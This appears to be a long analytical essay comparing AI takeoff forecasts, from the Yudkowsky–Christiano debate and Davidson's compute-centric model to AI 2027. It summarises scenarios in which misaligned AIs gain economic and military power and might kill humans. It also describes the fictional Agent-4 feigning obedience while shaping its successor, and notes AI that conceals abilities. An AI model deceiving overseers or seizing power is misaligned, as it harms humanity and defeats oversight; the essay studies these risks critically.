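Yudkowsky's most technical argument concerns AI that improves AI. Christiano had written that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops don't work that way and compared them to nuclear chain reactions. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, almost none are left after 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, there are about 22,000 times as many as at the start.

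Davidson's model has a threshold of this kind, where returns to software research equal one, but crossing it makes little difference at first. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips and the first doubling of software takes a month, ten doublings take 10.3 months with returns of 0.99 and 9.7 months with returns of 1.01. The second case does lead to runaway progress, but only after about 12 years. A nuclear chain reaction explodes because each generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. The comparison therefore supports a sudden takeoff only if each round of AI improvement is also very short, or if returns are well above one. Christiano assumes that AI will take years to go from mediocre to great at self-improvement, while Yudkowsky suggests a month, or possibly an hour.

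### The 2022 post

*Yudkowsky contra Christiano on AI takeoff speeds* (Alexander, 2022) condenses several blog posts and chat logs into a summary of this debate, presented as if it had all happened at once. Lay readers needed such a summary. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the original dialogues as hard to decipher, partly because the participants talked past each other, but calls Alexander's summary "incredibly clear and informative".

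Alexander writes that a slow takeoff would give people time to test AI slightly less capable than humans and to involve governments, but the outcome would then depend on many competing states and companies, with nobody in control. A fast takeoff could begin while the conventional view is still that transformative AI is thirty years away. Safety researchers would have to prepare their methods without testing them, and whoever built the AI first would have complete control. So the slower the takeoff someone expects, the more they should work on steering governments and companies, and the less on settling every technical detail in advance.

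Alexander also sides with Christiano on self-improvement. He suggests that in some laboratories, interns do most of the work and need a brilliant professor only for the hardest problems, so an AI could probably do two-thirds of AI research without being able to do all of it. Yudkowsky has to assume that AI tools help a little, then stop helping more as they improve, and then suddenly become superintelligent. Alexander thinks a prediction this specific needs its own evidence.

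That is a reasonable demand, but an exchange he quotes from the comments also weakens the case for smoothness. Matthew Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of how well a model predicts text. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that nobody could have told from those scores which one would make a model useful. A score can improve steadily while the abilities people care about appear all at once. Effective compute is also a smooth measure. Takeoff in Davidson's model is gradual partly because he assumed a smooth relationship between compute and the share of tasks AI can do, with only indirect evidence for what that relationship is.

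Yudkowsky and Christiano spent much of their discussion looking for a prediction they disagreed on. Both expect steady growth in the near future, but Yudkowsky expects it to end in sudden disaster. Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that "these worlds look the same until you are dead". Three months later they found a question to bet on, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025. Yudkowsky thought this slightly more likely than Christiano did. Alexander couldn't work out how the question connected to takeoff, and he told readers to move only a little towards Yudkowsky's view if it happened.

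Alexander declares the winner to be "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that most people still agreed with Christiano but had moved towards Yudkowsky. His first piece of evidence fits this, since forecasters on Metaculus gave Christiano's version of takeoff a 69% chance, down about four points after the debate. His second is a survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), in which the median answer moved from 5 to 7. He calls this a similar result, but 7 is on Yudkowsky's side of the scale, so the survey supports only the claim that people moved towards Yudkowsky.

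### Mount Everest and a number of years

In 2022 Alexander explained slow takeoff as a gradual exponential curve, although an exponential curve can become extremely steep. The 2023 explainer uses the example of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. This separates the question of whether progress jumps from the question of how much of it happens in a year, which the word "slow" had merged.

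Alexander had already used a version of this idea in the 2022 post to argue for Yudkowsky's position. He imagined an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the growth rate is the same. In 2023 he used the same point to describe the position of Yudkowsky's opponents.

Following Davidson, the explainer replaces "slow" and "fast" with a number of years. This is an improvement, because the old labels were used inconsistently. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as summarized by AI Impacts, defines a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. By that standard, three years is moderate. But in his 2022 post, Alexander described Yudkowsky's "lightning-fast" takeoff as lasting between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts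 measuring. Three years could count as fast by that description, yet a year later Alexander presented it as the gradual side's forecast.

Christiano's definition gives a different answer again, because Davidson's typical takeoff narrowly fails to count as slow. In Davidson's simulations, the median doubling time for world output is 21.1 years when full automation is ten years away, 8.4 years when it is five years away, 2.4 years when it is two years away, and 0.7 years when it is one year away. If growth rises smoothly between those points, the first one-year doubling begins a little under two years before full automation, and output grows about 1.9-fold in the four years before that, just short of the doubling required for a slow takeoff.

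The result is too close to settle the dispute, especially since the model leaves out deployment delays. Davidson thinks weaker AI might face longer delays than stronger AI, which would hold back early growth and push the result further towards "fast".

### Two schools

Alexander drops "slow" and "fast" as labels for takeoff and sorts the forecasters into two schools. The Open Philanthropy school expects AI's rise to be gradual, multipolar (with power spread among many actors) and potentially survivable. The MIRI school expects it to be sudden, singular and catastrophic. He says Davidson is trying to flesh out the Open Philanthropy side.

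This helps a newcomer see why people care about takeoff speeds, but it combines three separate questions: how fast takeoff will be, whether humanity will survive it, and whether power will be spread out. A gradual takeoff could still kill everyone, and a sudden one could leave a careful laboratory in charge. Davidson's model addresses only speed. It follows the world's largest training run without representing rival laboratories, so it can't show whether power will be spread out. Davidson also lists "AI kills us all if it's not aligned" among the milestones his framework can't predict.

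On the question it does cover, Davidson's report combines Christiano's continuous takeoff with the feedback loop that Yudkowsky had emphasised, though a reader of the explainer would expect it to defend Christiano against Yudkowsky. Near the end of his summary, Davidson lists several ways to think about his conclusions. The first, which he finds most useful, is that a fully continuous takeoff could still be pretty fast. In a footnote, he presents this as a reply to Christiano's 2018 essay, agreeing that takeoff is probably continuous but arguing that "it may yet be very fast". Further down the list, he describes the report as a quantitative version of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on why AGI would lead to accelerating growth. He also thanks both men for their feedback.

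Davidson includes his strongest case for a fast takeoff. Much of it rests on the small gap suggested by human brains and the room for investment to rise. He also argues that the period that matters for safety may be shorter than the one he measures. AI that could give a clear warning of its own dangers probably arrives after the 20% milestone, and AI that could kill everyone probably arrives before 100%. People will also see the warning some time after AI is first able to give it. If the warning came a year after 20% and the danger a year before 100%, a three-year takeoff would leave one year to respond. Alexander leaves out this point, which Davidson calls very important.

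Alexander's 2022 post made it clearer that a gradual takeoff might not be safe. It ended with a comment from Raemon, who thought the gradual scenario might be more frightening because plans made in advance may stop working as the world changes, and relatively dumb AI systems might kill everyone before a superintelligence exists. In 2023 Alexander still warns that even the "gradual" takeoff won't feel gradual, but he describes one school's takeoff as "potentially survivable" and the other's as "catastrophic", which encourages readers to treat speed as a measure of safety.

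### Chimpanzees and cheetahs

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. The number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, with no great effect on the world. It roughly quadrupled again between chimpanzees and humans, who invented mathematics, nuclear weapons and spaceships. AI developers might likewise scale up their models a hundredfold several times with modest results, then do it once more and get a model that could conquer the world.

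Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* calls this the "changing selection pressures" argument and says it has received little engagement despite its influence. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science, but evolution would not have selected for them until such abilities helped an animal survive. AI companies want useful systems from the start, so they should make any simple, valuable change as soon as they can. Alexander compares chimpanzees to a company with brilliant products and no sales department. Opening a sales department would raise sales from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the managers had forgotten about selling.

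Yudkowsky answers that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brain happened to be general enough for nuclear engineering. He accepts that deliberately training AI to be general should change the curve somewhat, but denies that anyone can conclude from this that AI nearly as general and valuable as people will come first.

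Davidson then improves the analogy so that Christiano's objection no longer applies. In the new version, evolution selects for speed all along. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then, by a freak coincidence, humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets. Speed still jumps despite this selection, because the winning approach looked poor until late.

Cheetahs had already come up in the 2021 exchange. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans weren't the fastest creatures on Earth as recently as 1,000 years ago, because general intelligence has to reach a high level before it outperforms muscles and tendons. Christiano answered that nobody was investing in better cheetahs. Gwern later objected that people had put enormous effort into breeding fast horses, and cars overtook the horses anyway. But according to Christiano, plenty of bad cars came before the good ones, so cars replaced horses slowly.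 He guessed that about a tenth of progress in the kinds of algorithm he knew came from large jumps.

The history of cars supports both sides. An engineer could have followed early cars as they improved, while an investor in horses had little reason to notice them until they became competitive. For AI, the early warning might be an obscure, poorly performing method that no large laboratory funds.

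In the explainer, Alexander summarises Davidson's response to his own thought experiment as "yeah, maybe, I guess". In the passage he quotes, Davidson says the evidence is two to three times as likely in a world where some new technique can suddenly make AI improve by orders of magnitude, so someone who gave such a technique a 3% chance should raise that to between 6% and 9%. Davidson keeps the update small because nobody has observed this imaginary evolution, it would be a single example anyway, and evolution differs from AI research. He writes that the two would be much more alike if AI research consisted of one massive training run.

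Davidson's published summary also tentatively gives about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range, a figure the explainer's text omits. He defines this as a single jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. At half an order of magnitude (OOM) a year, ten years of progress is five OOMs, enough to cross his entire best-guess gap at once.

The explainer also omits that Davidson adds roughly ten percentage points to the simulations' chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because of such jumps. Interpolating between his published percentiles gives a chance of about 15% in the simulations and about 25% in his own estimate. He thinks a takeoff of several years is more likely, but he is far from ruling out the scenario that worries MIRI.

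### New paradigms and the FLOP gap

Davidson adds that the argument from evolution could count as evidence for an extremely narrow effective FLOP gap. Alexander objects that a new paradigm isn't a narrow gap, because it might give better results with less computation, and a sufficiently smart person might think of it today, without waiting for training runs to reach a particular size.

Which description fits depends on what separated humans from chimpanzees. If it was mostly brain size, a quadrupling is only 0.6 orders of magnitude, so the gap would be narrow and a small increase in scale might take AI across the human range. If it was a new kind of brain, the equivalent for AI is a large jump in the software term of Davidson's formula. An invention that made training 10,000 times as efficient would add four orders of magnitude of effective compute without new chips. The gap would be as wide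 as before, but a laboratory would cross it almost at once.

Alexander is therefore right about new paradigms, and Davidson agrees in his summary that sudden jumps in progress could produce a fast takeoff even across a wide gap.

The date of the discovery would still matter. By the arithmetic of Davidson's sample calculation, a laboratory whose chips had just completed a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP could run only about ten AGIs, not 100 million. After an early jump in ability, the laboratory would have to wait for more hardware to run AGIs in large numbers, unless the new method also let AI run on much less compute.

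Alexander concludes that Davidson has mostly assumed MIRI's concerns away, and that readers can accept or reject a model of the current paradigm. This is accurate for the simulation, in which AGI comes from scaling up and improving existing approaches, but too strong for the report as a whole, because Davidson also adjusts for sudden jumps. He separates what AI can do from its effect on the economy, which accommodates Yudkowsky's argument that regulators may keep capable AI from affecting economic statistics. His framework does not similarly account for AI that conceals its abilities, because it can't predict when AI will become good at deception.

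### Open Philanthropy's forecasting record

Yudkowsky has since criticized Open Philanthropy itself, arguing in a LessWrong discussion that Bio Anchors reflects worse on the foundation than on Ajeya Cotra, because the foundation chose and rewarded the person whose opinion it wanted. He considers his critique of the forecast clearly correct in retrospect and says it had almost no effect. He had expected this because he saw the foundation as "irredeemably broken".

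Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, defended her model. He had replaced the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky saw this as a reason to distrust the method. He argued that if it could give 2030 or 2050 equally well, the forecaster must be choosing the inputs by intuition. Kokotajlo replied that using the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. Alexander had raised the same worry about forecasts that match the "vibes".

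Another participant thought Yudkowsky's judgement was too harsh, because Cotra had not claimed much confidence, her footnotes mentioned advisers who expected AI sooner, and she moved her own forecast substantially earlier within two years. These points are a good defence of her honesty and of the foundation's willingness to change its mind, but they don't answer the complaint that the original numbers influenced decisions in the meantime. The participants argued about that complaint without settling it.

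The same debate reached Davidson's report, whose draft came out two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A commenter raised and rejected the suspicion that the foundation had held the draft back until predicting early dates for AI became respectable. Someone who had helped engineer the model added that the basic argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. They said Davidson spent the next year adding features and answering feedback, and had a basically final report well before ChatGPT. The account comes from an insider, but it fits the amount of review such reports usually received.

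Alexander's 2026 retrospective, which partly defended Bio Anchors, drew a reply on LessWrong about method. Its writer accepts that people can often estimate an unknown quantity by multiplying rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically off by a factor of four to five. But the method fails when the forecaster doesn't understand one of the quantities at all, because that guess could be wrong by any amount.

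The objection is serious, but exponential growth limits how much it affects a forecast of dates. If training runs grow by half an order of magnitude a year, a 10,000-fold error in the estimate of the computation AGI needs moves its predicted arrival by eight years. There is no such limit on the forecast's error if the equations are wrong, or if no amount of 2020-style training would have been enough.

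The writer also criticizes Cotra for averaging several very different estimates. More than 90% of the computation in her evolution-based estimate comes from nematode worms, which had little bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander answers that the highest and lowest estimates cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. The writer compares this to an economist whose growth forecast gives 10% to the return of Christ and 10% to the arrival of helpful aliens, and argues that even if those cancelled out, nobody should trust the economist's other figures. Davidson adopted most of Cotra's distribution but lowered the probability that AGI needs more computation than evolution did, which gave less weight to the part the writer finds most absurd.

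The writer also attributes much of AI's recent progress to letting models think for longer before they answer, which training computation alone doesn't capture. This criticism fits Cotra better than Davidson, whose model included the tradeoff between training and thinking time, with a cap on how far one could replace the other. A commenter replied that the gain from longer thinking was largely one-time, because long thinking soon costs more than hiring people.

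### Whether to drop "fast" and "slow"

In 2026 the AI forecaster Thomas Larsen proposed abandoning the terms "fast takeoff" and "slow takeoff". He finds Christiano's definition arbitrary and sees no reason to study the worlds that meet it separately from those that don't. He also thinks the terms imply other beliefs, such as that in a slow takeoff people will have started taking AI seriously, or that AI will be much easier to make safe. He would rather people say when they expect a given milestone, or how many years apart they expect two milestones to be. His examples of milestones include automating coding, all AI research and nearly the whole economy.

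Davidson's estimate of three years is a forecast of this kind. Alexander adopted it in 2023, but by describing two schools he brought back the bundle of beliefs that Larsen objects to. One reply to Larsen agreed that "fast" and "slow" are bad names but defended the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress, which had been a main source of disagreement about AI safety for about ten years. People who exchange only dates may lose sight of the models behind them. Davidson's report avoids this better than most because it gives both the number of years and the assumption of continuity that leads to it.

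Christiano's definition is arbitrary, but applying it can reveal an inconsistency that is hard to see from dates alone. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out in 2026 that AI had not yet noticeably affected world output. In a slow takeoff, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. If the one-year doubling starts in 2029, the four-year doubling must have started by 2025. Anyone who expects AI to transform the economy that soon is therefore predicting a takeoff that Christiano would call fast, even if AI itself improves smoothly.

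## Takeover scenarios built on the forecast, and readers' responses

Alexander followed the explainer with "Tales Of Takeover In CCF-World", a post about who would be in charge after a takeoff like Davidson's. CCF, short for compute-centric framework, is his name for the model. Alexander wrote the post after talking to people involved with the report, and he especially thanks Daniel Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI. He imagines many AIs gaining power over several years, whereas the MIRI school expects one superintelligence to take over quickly.

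### Obedient AIs, lawful AIs and rival factions

In the first scenario, someone builds AI as smart as the smartest people, and within months millions of people have a brilliant assistant. Experiments and factories then become the main limits on research, so companies automate those too. The AIs do roughly what people want, perhaps because alignment, the work of giving an AI the goals its makers intend, turned out to be easy. Before anyone builds AIs that could destroy the world, people ask the AIs they still control for a way to remove the danger, and the plan works, although humans may not know how.

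In the second scenario, the AIs are only mostly aligned. They obey in familiar situations but pursue other goals in unusual ones, and by the time this matters they run most of the economy. Alexander compares them to humans, who evolved to want sex as a stand-in for having children and then invented condoms. By luck, the AIs' values differ enough that they find it useful to keep something like capitalism and democracy. Humans end up like Native Americans in the modern United States, with little money or power but the same legal protection as everyone else.

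Kokotajlo gives "something like this working" a chance of about 5%. Alexander doesn't say whether this is the chance that such a future happens, or the chance that humans survive if their AIs are partly misaligned. The second reading is much bleaker. Either way, the figure is Kokotajlo's personal judgement, not an output of Davidson's simulation.

The third scenario explains the pessimism. Alexander asks why Native Americans still have any land, and suggests that some Europeans had moral objections to killing them all, that the land isn't worth a last war, and that other groups would fear losing their own rights next. Misaligned AIs might not have those moral objections. Humans would become less able to do damage as AIs took over the economy and perhaps the armed forces. The remaining restraint would be the fear of setting a precedent, which Alexander calls the wild card because AIs might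 consider humans so different that killing them wouldn't threaten any AI.

The number of factions therefore matters. Kokotajlo imagined three to ten companies able to train the largest models, with every copy of a company's model sharing its values. A few huge factions could make treaties with one another and would have little need for laws that protect minorities. If each copy had slightly different values, there would be more factions and more room for humans to bargain. But Kokotajlo wasn't enthusiastic about making AIs more diverse, because the benefit depends on a long chain of assumptions.

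Alexander also asks why people wouldn't just stop making AIs. He answers that Native leaders knew the Europeans were a threat but kept inviting them into local wars, because a leader who refused European help could lose to one who accepted it. The United States and China might use AIs they don't trust for the same reason.

The post's most practical idea is an amnesty, in which a company or government promises that any AI that admits to being misaligned will get some of what it wants, such as a million paperclips or its own data centre with free electricity. Researchers could then interview the AI, work out where its training went wrong and recall other copies. An AI that could take over the world alone would refuse, but one that could otherwise only serve humans or join a faction might accept. Kokotajlo worries more about whether humans would keep their promise, because AIs have no legal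 rights and a frightened public might demand that the authorities shut the AI down. He wants somebody important to set up a framework in advance for keeping such promises.

### What comes from the model

Davidson's framework assumes continuous progress rather than deriving it. That assumption doesn't justify Alexander's inference that no single model could seize "the far technological frontier". If AI does all the software research, returns to that research are 1.25 and the first doubling takes a month, software improves about a thousandfold in six months. A company six months ahead of its rivals could then have an overwhelming lead without any sudden jump in progress. Davidson's simulation can't rule this out because it doesn't include rival companies.

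The millions of copies also come from Davidson, who makes them conditional on the laboratory having enough chips. But Alexander has assistants reaching millions of people within months, and the simulation omits the delays that would determine whether this is possible.

Alexander writes that the whole struggle would probably fit into the three or four years of Davidson's curve. But the first two scenarios begin with AI as smart as the smartest people, so they would start around the end of Davidson's three years, when AI can do all cognitive tasks. Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after that, which would leave the factions, and anyone hoping to organise an amnesty, only months to act.

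The scenarios' assumptions about what AIs want come from outside Davidson's model. On his Open Philanthropy page, Davidson writes that his framework can estimate when AI's mental output will exceed that of 10 billion people, but not when AI will have situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and its circumstances) or become superhuman at deception. He believes AI at the 100% milestone could take power "if it wanted to", and Alexander's scenarios are about whether it would want to.

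A careful reader could tell that much of the post came from conversation. Alexander attributes the 5% to Kokotajlo and describes his own shorter scenarios as stories that help show how some people think. But his opening sentence says Davidson's report forecasts that people will "hand control of big parts of the economy" to AI assistants, when Davidson forecasts what AI could do, not what organisations will let it do. Alexander never mentions that Davidson listed takeover among the things he couldn't predict, so a lay reader would probably think the political predictions came from the model along with the capability forecast.

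### From Davidson's playground to AI 2027

Kokotajlo had used Davidson's model for storytelling before these posts. In 2021 he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. When Davidson's draft came out, he put his own numbers into the playground. He lowered the training requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁹, narrowed the gap to two orders of magnitude and doubled the returns to software research to 2.5. With these settings, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, with runaway progress in mid-2028. This was close enough to his expectations that he tentatively adopted it as the story's continuation.

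In April 2025 his group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Alexander volunteered to rewrite the team's material in a more engaging style. OpenBrain's AIs take over the company's research during 2027, and one of them, Agent-4, pretends to obey while it prepares to shape its successor. The story has two endings, and humanity survives in one. The group counted almost a million visitors to its website in the first few weeks.

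The AI 2027 team used a simplified form of Davidson's model for the takeoff in an abandoned practice version of their scenario. They then built their own takeoff model and published it with forecasts of computing power, timelines, AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that these supplements turn a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution", and that many people had missed them.

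The story and supplements were less closely connected than this suggests. Kokotajlo later explained on LessWrong that the team wrote both in parallel over several months. They took the computing figures directly from a supplement but used the takeoff model mostly as a sanity check, and he couldn't remember how much it had changed the pace of events. Another forum member reported that most people he had talked to outside AI research were extremely surprised to hear that the models hadn't generated the story. Kokotajlo objected that the models had played a meaningful part.

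### Research milestones and speed-ups

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) starts takeoff at a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company can run 30 of these agents for every human researcher. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which meets the same standard across all AI research work. A superintelligent AI researcher then exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's median researcher and its best. The last milestone is superintelligence, which has a similar lead over the best humans in every cognitive task.

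For each step, they estimate how long people would need without AI's help or any increase in training computation. They then estimate how much AI speeds up the work. A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it.

| Step | Time for people alone | Speed-up, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
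| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The speed-up grows during each step. If it grows *k*-fold, at a constant rate for each unit of progress, then:

*calendar time = (years for people alone ÷ starting speed-up) × (1 − 1/k) ÷ ln k*

For the middle step, 19 years of work at a 25-fold speed-up would take about nine months. Because the speed-up grows tenfold during the step, the formula multiplies that time by 0.39, which gives about three and a half months. Overall, more than a century of human research fits into about one year. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

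Davidson's three years run from 20% to 100% of tasks across the whole economy, while chips and training budgets grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland start from one occupation in one company, hold training computation fixed and continue to superintelligence, so the two forecasts can't be compared directly. The closest match is between Davidson's estimate of less than a year from AGI to superintelligence and Kokotajlo and Lifland's last two steps, which take about half a year.

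Their 19-year estimate assumes that each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the value of AI's work by a fixed amount, a rule they describe as very similar to one of Davidson's. They suppose that automating the company's median researcher takes ten years of human research and matching its best takes five more, a 1.5-fold increase in cumulative research. The next milestone is twice as far from the best researcher as the best is from the median, so cumulative research has to grow 1.5-fold twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes another 19 years.

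These figures imply returns of about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland give Davidson's best guess as 2 in 2022 and 1.2 in his later work. (The 2 is probably higher than the 1.25 in his simulation because he doubles his measured returns to allow for new abilities.) The disagreement over this number is large enough to turn their very fast takeoff into a slow one. By their formulas, with the speed-ups unchanged, the middle step takes three and a half months with returns of 4, about 11 months with 2.3, and eight years with 1.2.

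They defend the higher number by arguing that Davidson mostly measures how much less computation new algorithms need to match old results, which misses abilities the old algorithms might never have reached. They suggest that Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years without matching the best programs. This argument is a good reason to think Davidson's measure is too low, but they admit the missing gains are hard to measure, so it can't establish that 4 is right.

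The speed-up estimates are also uncertain. AI 2027 gets 5 for the superhuman coder by multiplying guesses about savings such as fewer wasted experiments. The same method gives 417 for the superhuman researcher, which AI 2027 says "feels too high". It uses 25 instead, based partly on two small surveys, one of which covered eight of the team's friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It acknowledges that getting too high a figure for the researcher is a reason to doubt the coder's 5 as well.

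Some critics object that if a tenth of researchers' work can't go faster, AI can't make research more than ten times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that an AI could also choose better experiments. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even if nobody works faster. This approach differs from Davidson's, whose formula for bottlenecks allows for more work on each task but has no separate term for better choices.

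### The dispute over the dates

The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* concerns its forecast of when a superhuman coder will arrive. In 2025, the computational physicist and blogger titotal reviewed the code and concluded that the model's basic structure was highly questionable. The forecast extends METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a curve that grows faster than exponentially. Titotal plotted two such curves that fit the past data closely. By 2030, the time horizon becomes infinite on one curve but reaches only a few months on the other.

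Titotal also found that every simulation began with a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, despite the uncertainty in METR's data, and that the written description misrepresented parts of the code. Eli Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication. He agreed with some points and promised changes, but disagreed about method. He had already moved his dates somewhat later in response to earlier feedback, according to AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025).

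In December 2025, he and Kokotajlo added a notice to the takeoff forecast that it relied substantially on intuitive judgement. They considered this unavoidable because there wasn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That is a fair defence of making a forecast, but it doesn't address titotal's complaint that the graphs and code made the judgements look more rigorous than they were.

The group replaced both models that month. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the team now expects less help from AI before that point. The date still depends on how time horizons grow. When one reader made them grow exponentially with effective compute, the new model put automated coding in 2042. In August 2026, AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) still covered the question of when time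 horizons become infinite.

The team first set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI. They explained in a footnote that his median had moved to 2028 before publication, and that 2027 was now the single year he thought most likely. Readers of *AI 2027* could therefore learn one date and miss the range, much as readers of the explainer got three years without the percentiles.

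### Comments on the explainer

Of the first 55 top-level comments on the explainer, at least nine question or misunderstand what it means for AI to do 20% or 100% of jobs. One reader welcomes an AI that will climb into her loft and find the leak in the water tank. Another expects Microsoft's Copilot to let two people do the work of his eight-person HR team, and asks whether that means AI can do 75% of the jobs or has made the team four times as productive. A third thinks calculators, thermostats and farm machinery passed 20% long ago.

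Davidson's definitions, which Alexander loosened in the explainer, resolve most of these questions. One commenter who compared the post with the report asked whether "jobs" was a typo. Alexander corrected another error that a reader pointed out, a sentence saying that Cotra had changed her forecast after reading her own report, but the post still has "jobs".

At least two commenters took the orders of magnitude (OOMs) to mean physical computation. One asked whether Moore's Law would have to continue for another 12 OOMs, and whether the chips would boil the oceans. The other asked whether nine more OOMs would require a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy. In Davidson's model, much of the increase comes from better algorithms, which need no extra electricity. Alexander's short definition of effective compute evidently didn't make this clear to them.

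Other commenters found real weaknesses. At least three raised the shortage of training data, which Davidson leaves out. Another pointed out that 100 million AI researchers would need computing power to run their experiments as well as themselves. Several doubted that progress would keep accelerating, and one noted that aircraft went from the Wright brothers to Mach 3.5 in about 60 years and then got no faster. Davidson's model does limit how far progress can go, but Kokotajlo and Lifland report that its default ceiling on software efficiency is a trillion times the starting level, too high to matter before AGI.

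These comments show that some readers misread the post in these ways, but not how many did. Readers who understood it had little reason to comment, and those who misunderstood it without noticing couldn't report their mistake. Some commenters had already studied the subject. One, who criticised the playground because settings that should delay AI sometimes brought the "wake-up" closer, was paraphrasing his own earlier paper. Nobody appears to have tested what ordinary readers remembered, so it is unclear whether the explainer left most of them better informed.

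In a later post, quoted in *Tom Davidson*, an unofficial index of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls his own numbers very rough and refers readers to Davidson, among others, for more rigorous ones. A forum review alongside *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* calls Davidson's model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff" and urges people to try the playground.

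Some readers made mistakes even after going to Davidson's original report. In one forum exchange, a writer objected that Davidson had ignored the computation used for training. Kokotajlo replied that training computation was the most prominent variable in the model, and the writer admitted to skimming the introduction.
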